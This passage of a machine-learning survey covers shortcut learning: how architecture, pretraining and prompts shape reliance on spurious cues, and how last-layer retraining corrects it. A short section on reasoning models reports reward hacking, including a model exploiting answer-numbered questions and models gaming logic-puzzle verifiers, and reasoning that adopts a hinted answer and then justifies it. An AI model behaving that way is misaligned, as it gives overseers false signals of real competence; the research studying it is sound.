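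The networks were recurrent, updating an internal state after each word they read and then writing the output word by word. The researchers varied the unit that updates the state (a simple recurrent unit, a GRU or an LSTM) and the form of attention, which lets the network use its earlier states while writing. Unlike content-based attention, location-based attention selects among those states without using their contents. The table gives the median percentage, over 100 runs, of test questions that began with the correct auxiliary.

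| Unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | failed the training task | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

With location-based attention, GRUs and LSTMs tended to learn opposite rules, although practitioners often treat them as interchangeable. Part of the reason is that a GRU keeps its state values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so track positions. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%, and adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%.

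These preferences didn't carry over to a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should agree with "zebra", but a simpler rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every recurrent network that learned the task chose the nearest noun at least 95% of the time.

Only one design followed the grammatical rule on both tasks, with scores of 99% and 94%. It combines words in the order given by a parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases. It needed correct trees for both the input and the output sentence, but a user wouldn't normally have the output tree. With trees that ignored the grammar, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. Marking the correct trees with brackets in the text raised an ordinary GRU's score to only 35% on questions and left it at 0% on verbs.

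Architecture clearly affected which rule these networks learned, but so did the random seed. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90% across seeds. The training data could also outweigh the architecture. When the data supported only one rule, sequential and tree-structured networks learned either rule about equally well. The networks were small and used a vocabulary of 75 words, so the results are weak evidence of how much architecture matters after pretraining on billions of words.

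### Learning which features matter

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the amount of pretraining text affects whether a model relies on grammatical or surface features. They tested only RoBERTa models, which have BERT's architecture. Each of their 20 fine-tuning tasks paired a grammatical feature with a surface feature that predicted the label equally well. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". The test sentences had only one of the two features.

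Most models could learn either the grammatical feature or the surface feature on its own, even after little pretraining, but preferring the grammatical one took far more text. Models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface feature. Only the publicly released RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred the grammatical feature fairly regularly, and even it often chose the surface feature.

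Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched from the surface feature to grammar when counterexamples to that feature replaced between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely.

The evidence for the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words comes from a single model trained by another team. That model was also of the largest size in the study, and its training data included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. The trend in counterexamples is better evidence because it also appears among the models that Warstadt and colleagues trained.

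The type of surface feature mattered too. The models readily ignored sentence length but relied on title-case capitalisation far more than on any grammatical feature.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict such preferences before fine-tuning. They measured how easily a pretrained model can learn to detect each feature, using its description length: the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values with the help of a classifier that learns as the data arrive. If a model learns a feature quickly, few bits are needed. They compared the two features with the ratio

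$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL(spurious cue)}}{\text{MDL(core feature)}},$$

where MDL is the description length. A ratio above 1 means that the core feature is the easier one to learn. This is a way of measuring availability for a particular pretrained model. It differs from decodability because the researchers let the whole network change while it learned the feature.

In a test with artificial data, an LSTM was trained on lists of ten numbers in which the spurious cue was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough to stop the network from using the cue. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept using the cue even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

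The same pattern appeared with 20 pairs of features in English sentences. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to make almost no errors. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlations were −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, all of them transformers. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the relationship is causal. One could test this by making a feature easier to extract through additional training and checking whether the model then uses it more.

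### The role of a few counterexamples

Pretrained models do better on HANS partly because they learn more from the rare training pairs that contradict the shortcut. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned five models on MultiNLI. The HANS scores below cover all pairs in the dataset, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

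| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

The base model improved by 12 points when pretrained on ten times as much text and by 9 points when its size was tripled, although some of the 12-point gain may come from other differences between RoBERTa's and BERT's pretraining recipes. The gains from size fit the earlier finding that larger pretrained networks usually do better on MultiNLI's rare groups.

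Tu and colleagues then removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap from the training set. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and most of the pretrained models were close to 50% once 6.4% of the data was gone. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining therefore helped the models generalise from examples that contradict the shortcut, but didn't teach them to reject it without them.

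Those examples are scarce: Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, about 0.2% of the training set. The HANS paper gives 261, so the count evidently depends on how one matches the words. But 6.4% of the data is about 25,000 pairs, far more than either count, so the models probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

Fine-tuning for longer also helped. BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS here, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stopped rising after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. ViT-S showed the same pattern on Waterbirds.

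The benefit depends on how hard the exceptions are to learn. In a second task, models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the test pairs used the same words in a different order. Pretraining and larger size gave little consistent improvement. The training set contained only 247 counterexamples, and the test sentences were more than twice as long as those in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on examples of each kind, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but only approached 90% on the question pairs after nearly 12,000 examples.

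### A shortcut planted in the prompt

Larger language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and it means a model can pick up spurious cues from the prompt as well as from its training data. In the invented prompt below, the model has to supply the last label.

| Film review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive |
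| The plot makes no sense. This is a shortcut. | negative |
| The cast is superb. | positive |
| I left after an hour. This is a shortcut. | negative |
| I smiled from start to finish. This is a shortcut. | ? |

In the examples, a review could be negative because of what it says or because it ends with "This is a shortcut." These two rules give different labels for the last review. The planted sentence would not affect a model that learned nothing from the examples and relied only on what it already knew about film reviews, but a model that is good at finding what distinguishes the labels can find this cue as easily as any other.

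A rough formula helps to show why size could work in either direction. Let $m$ be the strength of the evidence in the review's wording, $n$ the number of examples that link the cue to the wrong label, and $g$ how much the model learns from each of them. The cue wins when

$$g\,n > m .$$

A larger model may learn more from each example, which raises $g$, but it may also understand the review better, which raises $m$. The result depends on whether $g$ or $m$ grows faster.

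In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested such prompts on two GPT-2 models and four OPT models. The cue was either a common word or a neutral sentence. They conclude that larger models rely more on the shortcut. The table shows their OPT results, averaged over four datasets of reviews and social media posts. Accuracy is in per cent and losses are in percentage points.

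| OPT model | Accuracy without a cue | Loss with the word | Loss with the sentence | Accuracy left with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 51.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 57.3 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 57.1 |

When the cue was the word, the largest model lost about twice as much accuracy as any other, but there was no steady trend among the smaller three. When the cue was the sentence, size made little difference, and on one dataset of product reviews the largest OPT model lost the least. The two GPT-2 models lost an average of 1 and 34 points from the word, but the smaller one had little accuracy to lose because it was barely above chance without the cue.

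Other results show how readily these models pick up a cue. In a prompt with eight examples, planting the cue in one lowered accuracy more than planting it in four. A cue at the end of the text lowered accuracy more than one at the beginning, and even a subtle cue such as Shakespearean style had an effect.

### Tasks that get worse with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse when trained with more compute, whether because of more weights or more text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. Entrants searched for such tasks, so the contest shows that these tasks exist but not how common they are.

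One winner, Hindsight Neglect, is close to a planted shortcut. The prompt contains ten correctly answered questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. In each of them, good bets happen to win and bad bets happen to lose. The final question breaks the pattern. David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. His expected result was

$$0.94\times(-50)+0.06\times 5=-46.70 \text{ dollars},$$

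so the bet was a mistake, although the outcome suggests otherwise. Small models answered at random. From about $10^{22}$ training operations, models increasingly followed the outcome and did worse than chance. GPT-4 did well.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest model has 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy still fell steadily on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The causes in the rows below are those McKenzie and colleagues suggest.

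| Suspected cause | Tasks | Worse with size | U-shaped | Better with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The model imitates errors in its training text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct examples in the prompt share a misleading pattern | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row concerns spurious cues in the prompt, and performance did not keep falling with model size on either of its two tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, it fell and then rose again (a U-shaped curve). On the other task, simple algebra questions with repeated answers, PaLM improved with size, though results in other model families had been mixed.

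Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium models can do only the distracting one, and large models can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The largest model was often no better than the smallest, so a U-shape doesn't mean that the problem is solved.

The conflict with Tang and colleagues may be partly due to the different ranges of training compute studied. If training compute grew in proportion to model size, OPT-13B used roughly 20 zettaFLOPs ($2\times10^{22}$ operations), less than a hundredth of what the largest PaLM used. That is not far above the point where accuracy on Hindsight Neglect begins to fall. The OPT models could be in the range where accuracy falls with scale before rising again, although nobody has shown that the planted-sentence results follow the same curve.

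Changing the prompt can also help. With a single worked example, accuracy on the four remaining tasks either followed a U-shaped curve or stayed flat as model size increased. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on most tasks improved further in models with at least 8 billion weights.

### Current models and models trained to reason

HANS has been public since 2019, so a current model could score well because its training data included the test. According to *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025), Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that large language models still relied on all three forms of word overlap, as well as on negation, position and style. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models also rely on links between a question's sentence structure and its subject area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative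 because the researchers couldn't confirm what data those models were trained on. The study did not test reasoning models.

A similar error occurs in arithmetic. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that ignored the order of operations even when it affected the answer. They did well on problems in a fixed format but failed when the premises came in random order. The survey also cites a study in which models had to link two facts without writing out the steps. Their performance fell to about a third once the researchers removed questions with a direct shortcut to the answer.

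Having a model write out its reasoning steps does not reliably prevent shortcuts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems in which certain input values reveal something about the answer. The models skipped intermediate steps more often on problems with those values. The paper compares this to a prompt that mentions a famous professor's preferred answer, which can lead a model to adopt that answer and then justify it.

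Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, can teach a shortcut because it rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes an experiment in which each maths question was numbered with its own answer. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights learned to use the number. Its reward rose sharply during training, but it failed when the number was missing or wrong. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports systematic shortcuts on a benchmark of logic puzzles in tests that included the GPT-5 family. Its controlled training experiment used a model with 7 billion weights, and the paper leaves open whether larger models would behave the same way.

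Agents can also learn to use a tool in response to a spurious cue. During training, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added a tag to factual questions, for which a web search is useful. Adding the tag to maths problems then raised the paper's measure of unnecessary searches by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. In the reverse experiment, maths problems carried a programming tag during training, and adding that tag to factual questions changed unnecessary code use by only −0.3 to +3.8. The tags were equally unbalanced in the two experiments, so predictivity alone doesn't explain the difference.

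Recent evidence on size is less direct. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models do worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in standard benchmarks. It explores answer length as the explanation, not spurious cues. Selecting the problems on which larger models did worse also exaggerates the effect, since some would qualify by chance.

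These experiments show that current training methods can still produce shortcuts, including in models that reason. They leave open whether a larger current model is more or less likely to use a given cue. Answering that would require a matched comparison of model sizes within one family, with and without the cue.

Such a test should also include cues the model ought to follow, because a model that ignored everything in the prompt would score perfectly on resisting shortcuts but be useless. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that the training made models follow cues less without making them better at telling which cues to follow. Scoring also needs care. When the prompt contained misleading examples, the Gemma and Llama models in the study often answered every example in turn, so a program that read only the first line of the output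 would have scored the answer to the wrong question.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have revived the recurrent design. They process text in order and compress it into a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can access each earlier word directly. Mamba's selection mechanism lets the current input determine what the state keeps. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) argues that this helps the model filter out irrelevant features. But a spurious cue is relevant to the training labels, so there is no obvious reason to expect this filter to remove it.

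There is some evidence that the design changes what a model learns from a prompt. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) trained small models on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the ones before it. In the simplest case, a good prediction comes from counting:

$$\hat p(b \mid a)=\frac{n_{ab}+\beta}{n_a+K\beta},$$

where $n_{ab}$ is how often symbol $b$ has followed $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often $a$ has been followed by anything, $K$ is the number of possible symbols, and $\beta$ is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. A Mamba with a single layer learned this method, while a single-layer transformer did not. Counting which label follows a planted sentence is a similar problem, so Mamba's recurrent design probably offers no general protection against prompt shortcuts.

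The position of a cue might matter more. According to *CLIMP* (2026), the influence of a state $k$ steps in the past shrinks as $\lambda^k$ in Mamba-2. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a word 100 steps back keeps 37% of its influence and a word 500 steps back keeps less than 1%. A state-space model might therefore be less sensitive than a transformer to a cue early in a long prompt and more sensitive to one near the end. But the selection mechanism can change how quickly this influence shrinks, and the transformers that Tang and colleagues tested already relied more on cues near the end.

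*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) still calls it an open question whether a fixed-size state fundamentally changes the concepts a model learns. A direct test for shortcuts would plant the same cue at different distances from the final question and compare a Mamba model with a transformer of the same size, trained on the same text.

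## Correcting a model by retraining its last layer

Last-layer retraining takes only minutes and suits a network that already computes good features of the bird but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed the group-balanced version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

### The procedure

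1. Train the whole network in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the feature vector $z_i$ of every image in a held-out set, usually the validation set.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset. It contains every image from the smallest group and an equal number of randomly chosen images from each of the others. On Waterbirds, that makes 4 × 133 = 532 images.
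4. Rescale each feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the subset, with a penalty on the weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times and average the resulting weights.

With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and $B_k$ for the $k$-th balanced subset, steps 5 and 6 compute

$$(w_k,b_k)=\arg\min_{w,b}\;\|w\|_1+C\sum_{i\in B_k}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\big),\qquad \bar w=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k .$$

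The term $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a smaller $C$ strengthens this effect. The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features for only 532 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helped most on CelebA, where a single fit scored 85% and the average of three fits scored 88.6%.

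In the balanced subset, the background carries no information about the bird, so giving weight to the background doesn't improve the regression's predictions. The feature extractor doesn't change and can still encode the background.

### Why the core feature is often still there

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

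| Training images | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that never saw an exception during training classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. A network's score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The toy classifier $s = 2b + c$ is therefore a reasonable approximation of these networks, and a new final layer can correct it by lowering the coefficient of $b$ from 2.

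ImageNet pretraining could explain much of this, so they also trained a small ResNet from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed the cue, a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit, a garment, or a car or truck. When the cue predicted the label correctly in 99% of training images, a linear classifier could decode the core feature almost as well as if the cue had been absent.

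When the cue was always right, worst-group accuracy was zero, and how much the network had learned about the core feature depended on whether that feature was a digit, a garment or a vehicle. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the top digits alone and then fitted a new final layer to classify the bottom half. The control scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on garments and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on the full images beat it on digits, with 99%, but only matched it on garments and vehicles. A core feature can therefore be decoded well from general-purpose features, even if the network learned nothing about it during training.

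### Gains over standard and specialised training

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to compare training methods, including group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for the chest X-rays, where it gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the harder of the two groups of sick patients. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

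| Dataset | Standard training | Standard, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| FMoW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| CXR-14 (AUC) | 68.8 | 71.6 | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

After correction, the two training methods are within 2 points of each other on every dataset where both were possible. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by weighting the features better rather than by improving them. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO models on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which suggests their final layers were already close to optimal.

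The comparison favours DFR in one respect, because DFR fits weights to the validation images while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. On FMoW, the new layer can also adapt to changes over time, because the validation and test images are more recent than the training images.

A balanced subset equalises the classes as well as the groups, so some of the gain could come from a shift in the decision threshold. Izmailov and colleagues also tested training with balanced classes and early stopping, which reached 74.5% on Waterbirds, far below the 91.1% after DFR. On CelebA it reached 76.8%, so class balance might account for much of the gain there.

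Correction also lowers average accuracy. In the original tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, it fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, but by less than a point on MultiNLI. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually predicts the label. A user whose images have the same mix would get more errors overall from the corrected model.

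### How the result depends on the base model

The same study by Izmailov and colleagues provides the strongest evidence on architecture. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMoW and 40 on CXR-14, then gave each a new final layer. The CNNs ranged from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and the transformers included ViT, DeiT and BEiT (a ViT pretrained on masked images). The researchers compared each model's ordinary average accuracy with its worst-group score after correction.

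| Dataset | Models | Points of corrected worst-group score per point of ordinary accuracy | Fit of a straight line ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMoW | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CXR-14 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, CNNs and ViTs show the same relationship between ordinary accuracy and the score after last-layer retraining. Ordinary accuracy predicts that score so well that knowing the type of network adds little. Architecture may still matter indirectly, by raising ordinary accuracy, but the models also differ in size and pretraining, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

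Changing the base model made more difference than changing the training method. After last-layer retraining, a ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on both versions of ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The ResNet-50 reached 91.1% and 89.4%. On FMoW, a ConvNeXt-Small reached 50.6%, 9 points above the ResNet-50.

The pattern was similar for text. On MultiNLI, correction raised BERT-base from 66.1% to 73.8% and DeBERTa-large, a newer transformer, from 81.2% to 84.8%. Even before correction, DeBERTa-large scored higher than the corrected BERT-base.

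#### Why the uncorrected score can mislead

A model's worst-group accuracy before correction is a less reliable guide than its ordinary accuracy to how well it will do after correction. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy before correction, at 51%. Its ordinary accuracy was 95.5%, below the 96.2% of a ConvNeXt-XLarge, and the models with the highest ordinary accuracy did best after correction. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% before correction but differed in ordinary accuracy, and so in how well they did after correction.

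Both scores tend to rise with ordinary accuracy, so they must be related across all 78 models. The uncorrected score is misleading mostly when someone compares models that are close together, or the same model trained with different settings. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ten times as much weight decay cut a ResNet-50's uncorrected score on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 24.1%, but its corrected score only from 92.9% to 88.0%.

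Training length has a similar effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that five epochs or fewer of training were enough for a nearly optimal score on every dataset once the last layer was retrained. Ghosal and colleagues saw an uncorrected ViT-S improve on minority images late in training. Those gains may therefore have come largely from how the network weighted its features, though nobody has tested this on the same ViT.

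Some training choices damage the features. Mixup lowered the corrected score on FMoW from 42% to 30%. The researchers suggest that blending detailed satellite images makes them too hard to learn from.

#### The exception for chest X-rays

CXR-14 doesn't fit the pattern, probably because the correction there is not meant to remove the cue. The dataset also contains no healthy patients with a chest tube, as far as Izmailov and colleagues know, so nobody can build a set in which the tube is uninformative. They therefore fitted the new layer to all the validation images without balancing them. Many of the base models were hard to improve this way, and the researchers suggest that these models already weighted their features correctly.

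#### Networks that never trained on the task

To find out where the features came from, Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a final layer to pretrained networks without fine-tuning them. A ResNet-50 pretrained on the smaller ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained only on the larger ImageNet, whose classes include many of the same birds, scored 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

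These scores show that a few hundred balanced images and a good pretrained network are nearly enough to solve Waterbirds. A high corrected score on it is therefore weak evidence that standard training on biased data preserves the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

MultiNLI and CelebA are better tests. On MultiNLI, BERT-base scored 37.4% without fine-tuning and 73.8% with it. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's score from 73.1% to 88.3% by fine-tuning it before the correction. On both datasets, training on the biased data improved the core features, even though the resulting model used them poorly.

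#### Pretraining strategies on one architecture

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the pretraining of one design, a ResNet-50, always using the smaller ImageNet. The scores below are percentages measured after correction, with AUC used for CXR-14.

| Pretraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMoW | CXR-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
| Supervised, with labels | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |
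| DINO (self-distillation) | 89 | 89 | 40 | 74 |
| SimCLR | 85 | 89 | 41 | 72 |
| Barlow Twins | 88 | 87 | 45 | 68 |

Supervised pretraining clearly leads only on Waterbirds and is within a percentage point of the best method on the other datasets. Small gaps mean little, since the same supervised ResNet-50 got a different Waterbirds score, 91.1%, in the comparison with group DRO.

Without pretraining, performance drops by 38 points on Waterbirds but only 2 on CelebA. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, which is probably enough for a network to learn hair colour from scratch. If pretraining doesn't cover the core feature, whether retraining the last layer can correct the model may therefore depend on the size of the training set.

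### Changing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tried a much smaller change to the final layer. They copied the model and trained a new final layer on the copy to recognise the cue, such as water or land. They then scored each connection in that layer by how strongly and exclusively it contributed to recognising the cue. The score combined the sizes of the activations and gradients with how they were spread across classes. They then edited the matching weight in the original model.

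If $w$ is the vector of weights for a class and $w_j$ the chosen weight, the full edit replaces $w_j$ with

$$f(w_j)=-\frac{\|w\|_2^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}.$$

This makes the class's decision boundary perpendicular to the old one while changing only one coordinate. A full edit usually goes too far, so the researchers mix the new value with the old one, using a strength $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_j^{\text{new}}=r\,f(w_j)+(1-r)\,w_j .$$

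Suppose the chosen weight is 0.1 and the squares of the other weights add up to 1. The full edit would change 0.1 to −20, and an edit at 13% strength changes it to about −2.5. Because the formula divides by the old weight, one connection among 2,048 can have a large effect.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Before | After the edit | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 75.3 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
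| ResNet-50, CelebA | 48.8 | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| ResNet-50, MetaShift | 62.1 | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 89.3 | 93.6 | – |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 94.1 | 95.4 | – |

On Waterbirds, the ViT started 14 points ahead of the ResNet-50, but the two were roughly level once both had been edited. The ViT's average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A ConvNeXt-Large with a whole new final layer scored higher than either, at 97.2%.

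The two CelebA rows are probably not comparable. Hakemi and colleagues took their ViTs from Ghosal and Li, who used a version of CelebA where the task is to identify gray hair. The ViT's starting score of 94.1% matches a ViT score on that easier task. It is far above 51%, the best uncorrected result on blond hair among the 78 models that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

The edit still needs labelled examples to teach the copied model the cue, although Hakemi and colleagues present it as needing no group annotations. For CelebA, they used 202,599 images with gender labels. This is more than the training and validation sets combined, so the images apparently included test images. They also choose $r$ by checking when the lowest accuracy shifts to a different group, which requires measuring each group's accuracy.

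The edit works less well when the cue shares features with something the model needs. In a test on odd and even digits, the researchers could remove every digit except 3 from its class, probably because 3 has few features that 8 lacks. They found the cue more entangled with other features on CelebA than on Waterbirds, which fits the weaker result on CelebA.

There is little evidence yet on newer backbones because much of the recent work still uses ResNet-50. However, *$A^2$* (2026) compares DFR with its own method, using the same ViT for both. Its method works on the input image to keep the cue out of the features.

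### When the features are not good enough

No final layer can use information that the feature extractor has lost. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed when standard training causes such a loss. In their model, the label depends on the core feature plus some noise with variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, and the cue is a copy of the label plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{cue}}^2$. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature a share of

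$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}$$

and the cue the remaining $1-\alpha$. If the cue's noise variance is four times that of the core feature, $\alpha$ is 0.8. If the variances are the other way round, it is 0.2.

Suppose the network passes on only this blend, so a new final layer can only rescale it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, restoring the core feature to full strength means multiplying the blend by five, which also raises the weight on the cue from 0.8 to 4. Once the correlation no longer holds, the cue is pure noise, and the correction has amplified it. In the favourable case, with $\alpha = 0.8$, the theorem limits the error after retraining to 1.25 times the lowest possible error.

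The proof covers a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, and a real network can pass the bird and the water to its last layer as separate features. But the prediction held in experiments on stacked images with networks pretrained on ImageNet. When the core feature was noisier than the cue, training on the biased data produced features that were worse for later correction than the pretrained ones.

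Waterbirds is an easy case by this standard, because the bird always determines the label and the background suggests the wrong label 5% of the time. A hospital could face the opposite case if doctors often disagree about the diagnosis but a metal token is always clearly visible. Ye and colleagues propose freezing some features learned without labels before training the rest, so that training on the labels cannot displace them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines medical images and reports that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

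Information can also be lost between the middle of a network and its end. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Their result is consistent with the earlier finding by Hermann and colleagues that shape was easier to decode from a ResNet-50 before the final averaging than after it.

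Retraining the last layer can reduce a model's reliance on texture, but much less than training the whole network does. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images repainted to make texture uninformative. Shape bias rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network is trained on such images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76% to 65%. When they retrained the layer on a mixture of ordinary and repainted images, accuracy fell only to 74.5%, and shape bias rose to 31%.

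### The held-out images and their labels

How well DFR works depends on the data used to retrain the last layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining sometimes seemed to help even on data as unbalanced as the training set. They found that it improved worst-group accuracy when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but not when the group balance was the same. Setting aside more of the same data is therefore unlikely to fix a model. They tested only ResNet-50 and BERT.

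It also matters that the network has not seen these images before. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the correction with balanced subsets of the training set:

| Images used for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Training images | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training images, with the minority groups left out of the first stage | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

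Memorisation probably explains the drop in the second row. If a network has memorised its exceptions, their features already predict the right answer, so the new layer has little to correct. Leaving the minority groups out of the first stage reverses most of the drop on CelebA and CivilComments. Someone with only a few labelled exceptions may therefore do better to save them for retraining the last layer.

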